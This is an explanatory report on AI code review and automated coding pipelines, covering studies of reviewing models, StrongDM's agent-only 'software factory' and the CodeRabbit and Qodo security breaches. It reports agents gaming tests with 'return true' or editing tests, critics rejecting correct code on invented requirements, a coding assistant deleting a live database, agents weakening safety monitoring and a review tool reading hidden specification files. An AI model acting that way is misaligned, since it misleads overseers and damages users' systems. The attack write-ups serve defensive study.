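A different model may still lack the information it needs to catch a mistake. Zietsman (2026) argues that reviewing AI-written code with AI is circular if there is no specification, because the reviewing model can only check the code against itself. If the two models were trained on similar data, they also share gaps in their knowledge. Using models from different families makes their errors less alike but does not supply the missing specification. Zietsman proposes writing executable scenarios first. For example, a scenario might state that when pages are numbered from zero, page 1 of a ten-item list with five items per page must contain items 6 to 10. A program can check this without relying on any model's judgement.

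Zietsman tested the argument in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. In each experiment, models reviewed every function five times without a specification, and Zietsman compared their reviews with scenarios written for the planted bugs.

The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and did not support the hypothesis. Claude found all five bugs in every run. It had no specification for the functions, but it had learned how leap years work. A critic therefore uses its general knowledge as well as the code itself to find bugs.

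The second experiment used bugs that violate the conventions of a particular industry. In the first attempt, the descriptions inside the code stated the conventions, which accidentally gave Claude a specification. Zietsman replaced them with neutral descriptions and reran the experiment. Claude then found three of the bugs in every run and a fourth in four of five runs, but it never found the fifth. That bug was in the method for estimating interest rates between known points. The code was ordinary and its arithmetic was valid, but bond traders use a different method.

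The third experiment added reviewers from other companies. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each found the bug.

| Function | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gas trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

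Claude and Codex come from different companies but missed the same two bugs, so using both would have caught no more bugs than using either alone. Adding Gemini would have helped with the fuel reserve bug, in which someone had swapped the required times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude misidentified the swapped values as the official ones in all five of its runs. The four reviewers made 20 attempts in total and never found the other bug, which allowed a code for the external cause of an injury to appear as the main diagnosis, something the medical coding rules forbid.

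These experiments show that such shared gaps exist, but 15 chosen bugs cannot show how common they are. Two of the four reviewers in the last experiment used models from Anthropic. The scenarios caught every bug, as expected, because their author knew where the bugs were. A real team would have to think of the right scenarios without that knowledge. Small clues also affected the results. When Zietsman removed an unused line from the gas function, Amazon Q's score fell from five to two. In an early run, Gemini's command-line tool read the specification files from the disk, so Zietsman had to repeat its reviews in a sandbox.

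Song's experiment gives some evidence against the simple form of the argument, because withholding the original request did not make the outside reviewers clearly worse. GPT-5.4's combined score barely changed, and the two Gemini models' scores rose by 2 to 3 points, though Song did not test whether these changes were larger than chance would produce. A reader can often spot a false statement or a contradiction without knowing what the author was asked to write.

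The argument is therefore strongest for faults that depend on what a particular customer intends. A critic can recognise the path traversal in the download endpoint from general knowledge, because almost nobody wants a file server to reveal system files. But neither a critic nor a static checker can tell from the code which customer should see which invoice. That rule has to come from outside the code, as a written requirement or as scenarios withheld from the generator, which the software company StrongDM uses. Zietsman also acknowledges that a specification can be wrong, in which case the pipeline confirms the wrong behaviour.

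### Critics that reject correct code

A model reviewing code can misapply even a written requirement. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met their requirements. Half of the programs were supposed to be correct and half contained bugs. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26 per cent of the supposedly correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected 73 per cent, and the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to none.

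Jin and Chen sorted the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14 per cent relied on a requirement the model had made up. Text accompanying a change can also mislead automated reviewers, whose verdicts may depend on features unrelated to correctness.

The rates are much lower for current models, and some of the original "false" rejections were justified. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag found that the released tests for one benchmark defined their checks but never ran them. After removing programs that failed stronger tests, Farrag still found defects in 79 of the programs labelled correct. In 29 of the 39 that a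 late check exposed, a critic that rejected the program had named the defect.

The table gives the share of supposedly correct programs that the critics rejected. The last two rows also include programs in Java.

| Models and labels | Verdict only (%) | Verdict, explanation and fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9 | 60.7 |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9 | 20.3 |
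| Newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Newer models, labels also checked against the requirements | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that critics had rejected. With those labels, the critics accepted only about 1 per cent of the buggy programs, whereas each reviewer in Song's experiment missed more than half of the planted errors. Farrag's critics used newer models, and they had a short function to read, a clear requirement and a single question to answer. A team that measured its critic on such functions could badly underestimate how much it would miss in a large change.

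When most changes are sound, even a low false rejection rate can make a large share of rejections mistaken. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty. At Farrag's rates for the longer prompt, the critic would reject nearly all ten and about five sound changes as well. If only one change in 100 were faulty, about six out of seven rejections would be mistaken. Without a developer to dismiss these mistaken rejections, an automated pipeline would probably send the sound code back for revision.

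Such a revision can break a correct program. Of 121 fixes that critics proposed for programs still considered correct after the checks, 35 failed the tests or did not run. Of the fixes for buggy programs, 93 per cent passed. A pipeline can reduce the risk by testing both the original and the proposed fix before replacing anything. Giving the critic the results of running the requirement's own examples lowered false rejections by only 1.5 percentage points on the labels checked with stronger tests, and made no clear difference on the final labels.

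A critic that is allowed to run code may still not test the change it is reviewing. Farrag also gave 300 of the programs to a Codex agent using GPT-6.2 Astra. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 of its reviews, and in 168 of those it wrote its own replacement program and ran only that. The replacement's success was not evidence that the submitted program was faulty.

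A second critic can increase false rejections. Suppose each of two critics rejects 6 per cent of sound changes and the pipeline blocks a change if either critic rejects it. If their false rejections are independent, the pipeline blocks 11.6 per cent of sound changes. If they always reject the same sound changes, it blocks only 6 per cent. Critics that err independently catch more faults, but they also send more sound code back to the generator.

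## StrongDM's software factory: no human writes or reviews the code

Most of the critics and checkers described so far read code. At StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can use a business's servers and databases, nobody reads the code. The company relies instead on a gate that runs the program and evaluates how it behaves.

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, set up a team with two colleagues in July 2025 to see how far they could get without writing any code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) calls the result a "software factory" and forbids people to write or review its code. People describe what the software should do, and agents (language models that use tools and work through many steps) write the code, test it and revise it. McCarthy adds that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on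 model use has room for improvement.

Dan Shapiro, who writes about AI programming, ranks ways of working with LLMs on five levels, from "spicy autocomplete" up to the "Dark Factory", where nobody looks at the code. The name comes from factories whose robots can work with the lights off. Willison (2026), who visited StrongDM's team in October 2025, puts it at the top level in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*.

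Shapiro's scale measures an agent's autonomy but not its authority, which is what its credentials allow it to do. Navneet and Chandra (2025), in *Rethinking Autonomy*, instead sort AI behaviour into suggestive, generative, autonomous and destructive actions. Their main example is a coding assistant on Replit that reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze. They blame the loss partly on excessive permissions and poor separation between the assistant and the live systems.

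### From tests to hidden scenarios

The team did not get very far until it added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. McCarthy's example is `return true`, a line that makes a function give the same answer to every question. It can pass a narrow test, and in access-control software it would be about the worst flaw possible. A hypothetical version in Python looks like this:

```
def can_open(user, document):
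    return True

assert can_open(finance_manager, budget)         # passes
assert not can_open(former_employee, budget)     # fails
```

If the tests include only the first check, the function passes and everyone can open everything. Adding the second check exposes the shortcut, but McCarthy also points out that an agent that can edit the tests may change them to match the code.

To address this, the team wrote scenarios, which describe how a user would work with the software from beginning to end. One might describe a contractor who asks for access to a folder, receives it and loses it when the contract ends. McCarthy compares the scenarios to a holdout set, which is data that researchers keep out of training so they can test a model on examples it has not seen. Willison likens them to an outside team of testers, an expensive but effective way to check conventional software.

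Hiding the scenarios stops an agent from rewriting them or writing code that handles only the listed cases, but only if the agent cannot reach them. McCarthy says the team "often" stores scenarios outside the codebase, which does not guarantee that agents never have access. In one of Zietsman's experiments, a reviewing tool found the specification files on the disk and read them. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. A separate machine with its own credentials would protect the scenarios better than a separate folder.

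Like any hidden test, a scenario also stops being independent once its result has been used to revise the code. McCarthy does not say how often the team replaces its scenarios or whether it reserves some for a final check.

The team scores the results by "satisfaction", its estimate of the share of all recorded runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user. McCarthy says the team dropped a simple pass or fail because much of its software itself contains language models. Such software can give different but equally good responses to the same request, and a fixed test would reject some of them, so judging the responses often requires another language model. Repeated runs also reveal intermittent faults that a single passing test would miss. But the score is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts, and it gives a harmless failure the same weight as a dangerous one.

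StrongDM's software has to work with other companies' services, so the team built copies of six of them: Okta (which manages employees' logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The copies, which McCarthy calls the "Digital Twin Universe", imitate each service's API, the interface through which other programs use it. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies without reaching the real services' usage limits, paying their fees or setting off their abuse detection. They can also test failures that would be dangerous on a live service. An agent that works with a copy of Okta doesn't need credentials to the real one, which limits the damage it could do.

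Agents wrote the copies too. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's full public API documentation and had it build an imitation. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, later explained that the team also wanted them to be fully compatible with each service's most popular public client libraries, the code other programs use to communicate with the service. Those libraries are a useful check because StrongDM's agents did not write them.

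The team cannot check everything with client libraries, however. Suppose the documentation doesn't say clearly whether removing an employee from a group also cancels file links the employee has already received. The agent that builds the copy and the agent that builds the product both assume that it does. Every scenario passes on the copy, but the employee's links still work on the real service. The team could catch such errors by running a few scenarios on the real services and comparing the results.

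### A high score and a rare flaw

The software that Willison saw managed users' permissions across several connected services. A simple program of that kind might give employees access to shared folders. When an employee requests a folder, the program looks up the employee's department and sends the folder's owner a request for approval. But it doesn't check the department again after the owner approves, so someone who leaves the finance team while the request is waiting can still get access to the payroll folder.

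The factory runs 2,000 scenarios five times each, for a total of 10,000 runs. In 98 of them, the program responds slowly or sends a confusing message. In another two, an employee moves at the wrong moment and receives a folder that should be off limits. If the judge marks all 100 as failures, satisfaction is 99.00 per cent. If the judge overlooks the two security failures, it is 99.02 per cent. An agent trying to raise the score would gain more by rewording three confusing messages than by fixing the security flaw.

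The judge may well overlook them, because it has to decide whether the user would be satisfied, and the employee got the folder they asked for. The people whose salaries are in the folder have a reason to complain, but they do not appear in the scenario.

The flaw might also never show up. If it affects one run in 5,000 on average and the runs are independent, there is a 14 per cent chance that 10,000 runs will miss it. When *n* independent runs produce no violation, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence), so 10,000 clean runs rule out only rates above about one in 3,300. At 3,000 runs an hour, it would take about six weeks of clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a million, and a change to the code could make the earlier runs irrelevant.

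Even that figure would apply only to ordinary use. An attacker who discovers the flaw can trigger it every time by requesting a folder just before a change of department.

After each run, a stricter gate could use an ordinary program to compare the folders each employee can open with the folders the rules allow, and block the release if there were any mismatch. This check wouldn't rely on a language model's judgement, but someone would have to write the rule down first. StrongDM says on its blog that people define "the constraints that matter" as well as the scenarios, but it doesn't say whether breaking a constraint blocks a release or only lowers the score.

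### The case for removing the reviewer

McCarthy argues that when developers used earlier models repeatedly on the same code, errors built up until the product collapsed, but that long tasks began to "compound correctness rather than error" with the second version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, released in October 2024. If that is true, letting the agents continue improves the software, and a person who stops them to read the code mainly slows them down.

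Suppose each round of work breaks a share *b* of the sound parts of a program and repairs a share *r* of the faulty ones. Over many rounds, the faulty share settles at:

```
b / (b + r)
```

In the earlier example of repeated revision, this share was 20 per cent. For a model that breaks 1 per cent and repairs 50 per cent, it is about 2 per cent. A program that starts above that share will improve, which fits McCarthy's description. But agents repair faults mostly when a test or scenario reveals them, so *r* is close to zero for flaws that no scenario triggers, such as the payroll flaw. A better model will add such flaws more slowly, but they can still accumulate while the satisfaction score rises.

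McCarthy gives no measurements to support the claim about compounding. The experiments on repeated revision described earlier partly support it. Newer models write more secure code, but GPT-5 still produced fewer correct and secure programs from a series of three requests than from one.

The other argument is that human reviewers cannot keep up. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes the queue of pull requests waiting for review as the new constraint on software teams. Anthropic responded by launching a set of agents that review code.

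Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) reports that two people merged 931 pull requests in November 2026, about 31 a day, compared with 31 in all of April. If each pull request took half an hour to read, each person would spend nearly eight hours a day reading code, weekends included. In practice they would skim, and a careless approval can be worse than none if everyone who later relies on the code takes it as proof that somebody checked. A long review queue also delays security fixes. Google already describes its engineers' review of CodeMender's automatic patches as temporary.

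These are good reasons to leave some of the code unread, but not all of it. Of 31 changes in a day, perhaps two affect the code that controls who can see what, and a person could read those two carefully. Osmani (2026) takes the view stated in the title of *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates*. The two-person team partly works this way. An owner must approve changes to the database. Before a release, a person looks over the visual changes and checks how many records a database update will affect. After the release, someone signs in and tries the product.

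That team also has a direct defence against `return true`. For each pull request, the agent must break the fix, run the test to confirm that it fails, and then restore the fix. A test that passes whatever the code does cannot meet this requirement. Before relying on most of its automated checks, the team likewise requires proof that they can reject something.

The team's hotfixes, or urgent changes to the live product, did not increase as its output grew. It made eight in August, when the product launched, including seven to repair defects, and four in November, including one to repair a defect. This is encouraging, but a problem only gets a hotfix if someone notices it, and a flaw that lets a former finance employee open the payroll folder might go unnoticed. The team also has no known connection to StrongDM, so its record cannot substitute for StrongDM's.

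StrongDM has published much less about its results. McCarthy gives no defect rates, security findings or satisfaction scores. No later figures from the company or users of its method have turned up, nor has any outside measurement of the security of the factory's software. StrongDM may since have changed owners, as Biometric Update reported in January 2026 that the security company Delinea was acquiring it.

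Outsiders can examine two projects that Willison says the team released publicly. One is cxdb, about 32,000 lines of code for storing agents' conversations and tool results in a record that cannot be altered afterwards. Researchers could audit that code, and such a record would help a company trace a faulty change to its origin. The other is Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory. Its repository contains no code, only three documents that users give to their own coding agents, which then write the program. Two users can end up with different programs, so a security test of one would not show that the other was safe.

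### The Stanford critique

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* criticises StrongDM's approach on technical and legal grounds. The technical objection is that the judging is circular, because the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. Human testers' tests are useful because their assumptions differ from the programmer's, and this difference shrinks when one model does both jobs.

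The evidence on shared errors supports this concern, and using a judge from another vendor would only reduce the problem. McCarthy does not say which models do the judging. Scenarios written by people can make the process less circular by supplying the customer's own rules, which neither model could work out from the code.

It is unclear how much of this information comes from people. The critique says that humans curate the scenarios, but later says that no human wrote the test. Both could be true if models draft the scenarios and people choose among them. A caption in McCarthy's account refers to "synthetic scenario curation", which suggests that models write at least some of the scenarios. People who choose from a model's suggestions may never think of cases the model left out.

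The critique also argues that nobody is clearly accountable for code that no one has seen. If a customer asks how StrongDM made a product, an honest answer would be that agents wrote it and other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services. Buyers and auditors have no standard for judging whether a satisfaction score is high enough. The sales contract probably also contains the "as is" disclaimer that software companies have used for decades.

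That answer is hard to evaluate, but responsibility is easier to trace than the critique suggests, because a company can be responsible for a product even if no employee has read all of its code. Conventional software often includes open-source libraries that nobody at the company has read. A factory that records the request, the model version and the test results for every change might even have a better history of its code than many ordinary companies have.

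Finally, Stanford Law School warns that as people stop reading code, they become more confident, scrutinize less and lose the ability to catch a serious failure without noticing the loss. The critique offers no data for this prediction. The loss would matter most after a security incident, when the team might have to ask the agents that missed a flaw to explain and repair it.

The team could address part of this worry by making a small exception to the ban on review and having people read a random sample of changes after the merge, when it would delay nothing. If they read 30 changes a month and found no faults in a year, the share of faulty changes would probably be below 1 per cent, assuming they recognised the faults they saw. This would keep the readers in practice and give the company an estimate of the share of faulty changes, which it cannot get from its satisfaction score.

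### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Stanford Law School goes further and claims that no regulatory framework addresses this way of producing software. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) shows that this claim is too strong. The Act sets security requirements for connected hardware and software products supplied commercially in the EU, and its preamble calls them technology-neutral. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. It makes no difference whether an employee, a contractor or a language model wrote the code. If Delinea sold factory-built software under its own name, it would be the manufacturer.

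Among other things, a manufacturer must:

- assess the product's security risks, act on the assessment from planning through to maintenance, and keep it up to date
- take care that third-party components do not compromise the product, and tell a component's maintainer about any vulnerability found in it
- prepare technical documentation that includes the risk assessment, and keep it for at least ten years
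- deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time
- report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents.

The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and the other duties on this list apply from 11 December 2027. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before 11 December 2027. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix.

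The deadlines run from when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that attackers are exploiting the flaw. A team that has never read the code can still meet them if its agents diagnose the problem quickly and correctly. Otherwise, the team has to start learning how its product works during the attack.

Access-control software such as StrongDM's may face stricter checks before sale because it is an obvious candidate for the Act's class of "important" products. One criterion for that class is that a product mainly performs functions critical to the security of other systems, such as securing authentication and access.

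However, much of what a software factory produces could fall outside the Act. The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run themselves. Software that runs only on the supplier's servers is usually outside its scope. According to the Act's preamble, a separate EU directive covers cloud services, including software as a service.

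#### Whether the model is a component

The manufacturer's duty of care over third-party components probably does not extend to a rented model that writes the code, if the manufacturer uses the model only to build the product. The European Union defines a component as software or hardware "intended for integration into an electronic information system", and the duty concerns components that the manufacturer integrates into the product. A customer who installs the finished program receives the code that the model wrote, but not the model.

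The Commission's guidance is consistent with this reading. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, a manufacturer's internal systems, including the pipelines that build and deliver its software, do not count as "remote data processing solutions", the remote services that the Act treats as part of a product. However, the guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

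On this reading, if the generator adds a small open-source library to the product, the manufacturer must take care over that library but has no equivalent duty to examine the model that wrote everything else. The reading also makes the generated code the manufacturer's own, so the manufacturer must ensure that it meets the security requirements. The risk assessment must also inform the development phase, and for products made in series the manufacturer must take account of changes in the development process, which arguably include replacing the generator with a new model.

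The answer may be different if the finished product uses a model while it runs. The model then does part of the product's work, so the manufacturer has much stronger grounds to treat it as a component and examine it as one. McCarthy says that much of the team's software has an "agentic component" of this kind.

#### What would count as evidence

The Act does not require manufacturers to have a person read the code, so it does not prohibit StrongDM's second rule. But Orrick explains that a manufacturer must judge the remaining risks against the level of security the Act requires, not against its own risk tolerance or costs. A company could not defend the payroll flaw by pointing out that satisfaction was above its chosen threshold. The guidance also expects manufacturers to review their tests as new threats appear instead of mechanically repeating the same ones. A factory that kept the same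 scenarios for years would have trouble meeting that expectation.

Stanford's complaint about missing standards is better supported. The EU plans to publish harmonised standards, and a manufacturer that follows one can presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, no standard could yet be used this way for any kind of product as of 27 July 2026. The timeline on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists further standards for October 2027, less than two months before most of the duties begin. Until suitable standards exist, each manufacturer has to argue for itself that its testing is adequate.

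The critique's question about who is liable also has at least a partial answer in EU law. Under a separate directive mentioned in the Act's preamble, manufacturers must compensate people injured by unsafe products, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. An injured person would therefore not have to show that somebody should have reviewed the code.

Once the remaining duties apply, the authorities enforcing the Act can ask a manufacturer for the documents needed to show that its product complies. A satisfaction score of 99 per cent would be weak evidence by itself, because it would not show an inspector whether the other 1 per cent were confusing messages or open payroll folders.

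## CodeRabbit: a static checker that exposed a million repositories

The gates described so far do harm by letting faulty code through, but an attacker can also target a gate itself, because it is a program that opens files written by strangers, often with access to valuable credentials. In January 2025, Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security showed how to attack CodeRabbit, a hosted service that reviews pull requests with language models. Through a static checker that CodeRabbit ran on submitted code, Amiet obtained a key that gave access to about a million repositories, where projects keep their code and its history.

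### How the checker came to run an outsider's program

Once a customer installs CodeRabbit on a repository, the service reviews each new pull request and posts comments on it. It also runs static checkers on the code and uses their output to improve the comments. It supports dozens of these checkers, including RuboCop for Ruby.

A team chooses its RuboCop rules in a configuration file, which can also name extensions that add new rules. RuboCop only reads the code it checks, but it runs the extensions, which are Ruby programs. Developers who run RuboCop on their own projects have usually chosen the extensions themselves. CodeRabbit, however, ran RuboCop with whatever configuration it found in the submitted repository, so the author of a pull request could choose an extension and supply its code.

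This is remote code execution, in which an outsider runs a program of their choice on someone else's server. MITRE lists the underlying weakness as CWE-829, including functionality from a source an outsider controls.

CodeRabbit's standards required such tools to run in a sandbox, but RuboCop ran outside it. RuboCop could therefore read the production service's environment variables, where CodeRabbit kept credentials. The credentials included keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the password to CodeRabbit's database, and the private key CodeRabbit uses to identify itself to GitHub (Amiet, *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, 2025).

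The GitHub key was the most dangerous. The access tokens GitHub gives apps soon expire, but anyone who holds an app's private key can keep requesting new ones for any repository where a customer has installed the app. An attacker with no prior access to a repository could have copied its private code, rewritten its history or replaced its downloads with malware. CodeRabbit reviews its own code with its product, so the key also gave access to the company's private repositories.

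The one million figure comes from CodeRabbit's website. Amiet notes that it probably includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms, which the GitHub key would not give access to. Customers had installed the GitHub app more than 80,000 times, each time for one or more repositories. Amiet tried the key on only a couple of installations, to avoid disrupting the service.

While Amiet's program was running, CodeRabbit's language model reviewed the same pull request and correctly warned of a critical security risk. The warning was a comment for the people deciding whether to merge the code, so it had no effect on the checker and could not prevent the harm. INDICT's critics, by contrast, reviewed code before the interpreter ran it.

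By the test given earlier, this was not a pure interaction failure, because the deployment was at fault for breaking a rule that CodeRabbit already had. RuboCop is designed to load extensions, GitHub is designed to accept valid keys, and the model worked as intended. How far the damage could spread still depended on how CodeRabbit had connected the parts.

### Removing one fact at a time

Four facts combined to expose the repositories. The table shows what would have happened if CodeRabbit had removed just one of them.

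| Fact | Effect of removing it alone | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| RuboCop used configuration from the pull request | Prevents this attack | Similar attacks through other checkers |
| RuboCop could load extensions | Prevents this attack | Similar attacks through other checkers |
| RuboCop's environment held credentials | Greatly reduces the harm | An outsider's program on a production server |
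| CodeRabbit had write access to the repositories | Reduces the harm | Theft of private code |

According to its *RuboCop* documentation, CodeRabbit now generates or wraps the configuration itself, allows only 15 named extensions, and skips RuboCop if the submitted file lists any other. It has a similar policy for ESLint, a checker for JavaScript. A smaller problem remains, because the author of a pull request can switch off a checker by requesting a forbidden extension. This is dangerous if the pipeline treats missing results as harmless.

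The security company BoostSecurity's catalogue *Living Off the Pipeline (LOTP)* lists development tools that can run an attacker's code when a pipeline uses them on untrusted changes. Many do so through intended features. The most frequent method in BoostSecurity's *Exploiting CI/CD with Style(lint)* is a custom module that a static checker or code formatter loads. Amiet considers it practically impossible to block all such methods across dozens of tools that keep changing. It is safer to assume that outsiders can run code through the tools, and to give the tools no secrets and as little network access as possible.

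RuboCop could not simply have leaked the GitHub key if its environment had held no credentials. A program on the production server might still have found secrets elsewhere, attacked internal services, or read other customers' code. *50% faster merge and 50% fewer bugs* (Giannini and Gill, 2025) describes a design in which each server instance could handle eight reviews at once and kept the repositories in memory.

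Removing CodeRabbit's write access would have prevented attackers from using it to tamper with code, because GitHub rejects requests that exceed an app's permissions, but they could still have read private code. Vendors also cannot always give up write access. *GitHub Permissions*, from the small code-review vendor Crocodile, explains that the company's app never modifies code and needs write access only because GitHub requires it for marking comment threads as resolved.

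A credential that works for only one repository limits the damage more. CodeRabbit's *Our security posture* (2025) describes a newer design that gives each review its own sandbox, with a short-lived token for the repository under review and no other secrets. The sandbox cannot reach CodeRabbit's internal network. A successful attack would expose only that repository, but the company overstates the protection when it writes that an attacker who broke in "would find nothing of value". When a stranger submits a change to a public project, the token in the sandbox gives access to that project, and tools may still connect to the internet. If the token allows writing, the stranger could use it to alter the project.

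Cloud providers are beginning to make such isolation easier. Google Cloud has released a preview of sandboxes for untrusted code. According to IT Brief New Zealand, programs in these sandboxes cannot read the surrounding service's environment variables and have no outbound network access unless a developer allows it.

### A fast repair and an uncertain past

Kudelski Security reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within one hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three, and within twelve deployed a fix that moved RuboCop into the sandbox. It then audited its other services, found none running outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks to stop anyone from deploying one outside it.

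CodeRabbit says in its headline that "No customer data was accessed", but in the text below it says only that an investigation found no evidence of access. The difference matters because a thief using the private key would have looked to GitHub like CodeRabbit. To find one, the company would have had to compare GitHub's record of requests with its own record of reviews, going back to when RuboCop first ran outside the sandbox. CodeRabbit does not say in its account when that was or how it searched for earlier misuse.

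An employee posting on the forum Hacker News as curuinor also said that no customer data was affected, and several readers asked how the company could know. Replacing the key stopped anyone from using it again, but it could not undo any earlier copying of private code.

### What a customer could have known

Before the report, a careful customer could have learned three of the four facts. GitHub publishes the app's permissions. CodeRabbit documented that its service used any RuboCop configuration it found in the repository, and RuboCop's developers documented that extensions run as code. Amiet began with the same documentation. But only CodeRabbit could see where RuboCop ran and which credentials it could read, and the company seems not to have noticed the problem until an outsider reported it.

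In September 2024, CodeRabbit told customers on its *Zero-data retention* page that each review began in an isolated environment, which gave them reason to think that RuboCop was safe. By January 2025 at the latest, RuboCop was running outside such an environment. Customers could not have detected this from their reviews, because RuboCop reports the same faults inside a sandbox as outside it.

The same page advertised a SOC 2 Type II certification. For a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines a company's controls for security and related matters. A Type I report covers the controls at one point in time, while a Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period. The Type II reports that GitHub (2024) announced covered six months. A Type II report is therefore better evidence than a vendor's promise, but its value depends on which controls the auditor tested.

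The auditor starts from the company's description of its own system. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), a public example from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes management's system description and formal assertion. CodeRabbit provides its report on request. Without the details, a customer cannot tell whether the auditor tested the sandboxing of every tool, tested a sample that did not include RuboCop, or finished before RuboCop moved outside the sandbox.

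Asking the vendor did not necessarily help either. In June 2025, after the repair but before the flaw became public, the open-source networking project OVN-Kubernetes was starting to use CodeRabbit. A contributor asked what prevented the service from pushing code to any branch. CodeRabbit's support team replied, in a discussion started by Seetharaman (2025), *Turning on AI code review assistant's in OVN-Kubernetes project*, that write permission did not mean the service could push code, and described its access as minimal.

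In that answer, the support team confused what the service normally did with what its credentials allowed. The permission did allow pushes, which made the stolen key so dangerous. The team also wrote that CodeRabbit could not edit other people's comments, although project members had just seen it add a description to someone else's pull request.

The project had a better safeguard of its own, a GitHub rule that let only certain people push to the main branch. Such a rule works even if the vendor's answer is wrong, but it does not stop a thief from reading private code. A project also has to protect its other branches and release files separately.

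The project's members could not easily have learned about the January flaw. In April 2025, Giannini and Gill (CodeRabbit's chief executive) named RuboCop as a tool whose extensions needed a sandbox, but did not mention that it had recently run outside one. CodeRabbit and Amiet published their accounts on 19 August, almost seven months after the report. Even then, the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier security teams use to look up vulnerabilities, according to BeyondMachines' *CodeRabbit patches remote code execution flaw exposing repositories*.

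CodeRabbit now suggests questions that customers should ask any code-review vendor, including how the vendor responded when a researcher reported a flaw. This question is especially useful because customers can compare the vendor's answer with the researcher's account.

CodeRabbit has meanwhile begun to request write access to workflow files, which specify the programs GitHub's automation runs and can give them a project's other credentials. Amiet noted in 2025 that the lack of this permission limited what an attacker could do directly. The company says its agents need it to repair failing builds and that reviews never use it. In *LLMs Behind Bars*, a presentation from CodeRabbit, Pai reports more than two million repository installations. The private key should now be much harder to steal, but anyone who stole it could do more damage.

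### The same pattern at Qodo

Amiet had already found similar flaws in PR-Agent, an open-source review tool later renamed Qodo Merge. *Careful Where You Code* (Amiet, 2024) describes how people commenting on a pull request could change the tool's settings and make it reveal its credentials. The recommended setup on GitHub gave the tool write access to the project's code.

Qodo, the company behind the tool, responded with a list of settings that comments could not change. Amiet found a way around the list, Qodo extended it, and Amiet got around it again. Like deleting "../" from a file name, the fix blocked particular ways of writing the attack, but the library that handled the settings could still interpret an outsider's text as instructions.

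The hosted version, Qodo Merge Pro, had more than 15,000 installations with read and write access to code. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the service accepted settings from a submitted repository that made it reveal its environment variables. These included a key with administrator rights over one of Qodo's Amazon cloud accounts. Qodo issued a fix the next day.

In September, Amiet used another feature of the same library to run a program on the production server, and found the same key with the same rights. Qodo had fixed the first flaw but left the exposed key in use for about five months, whereas CodeRabbit had replaced its credentials within three hours. Qodo then replaced the key and disabled the library's dangerous features.

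Qodo told Amiet that the key belonged to a development environment with no customer data. Amiet pointed out that several secrets and a server in the account had "prod" in their names, and Qodo replied that these were misnamed. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but according to Amiet, control of the production server would have been enough to reach customers' repositories without the key. Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* confirms that the researcher reached sensitive credentials and reports no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

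The Qodo case repeats the CodeRabbit pattern, with a settings library in place of the static checker. Sandboxing the checkers would not have been enough at Qodo, because the service itself interpreted an outsider's configuration.

Two vendors are too few to show how common the pattern is, especially since Amiet was looking for such flaws, but other researchers have found related ones. Check Point Research found that settings in an untrusted repository could make Anthropic's Claude Code run commands without the user's approval. SC Media reported in August 2026 that a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, exposed credentials in the environment of the process that started the agent.

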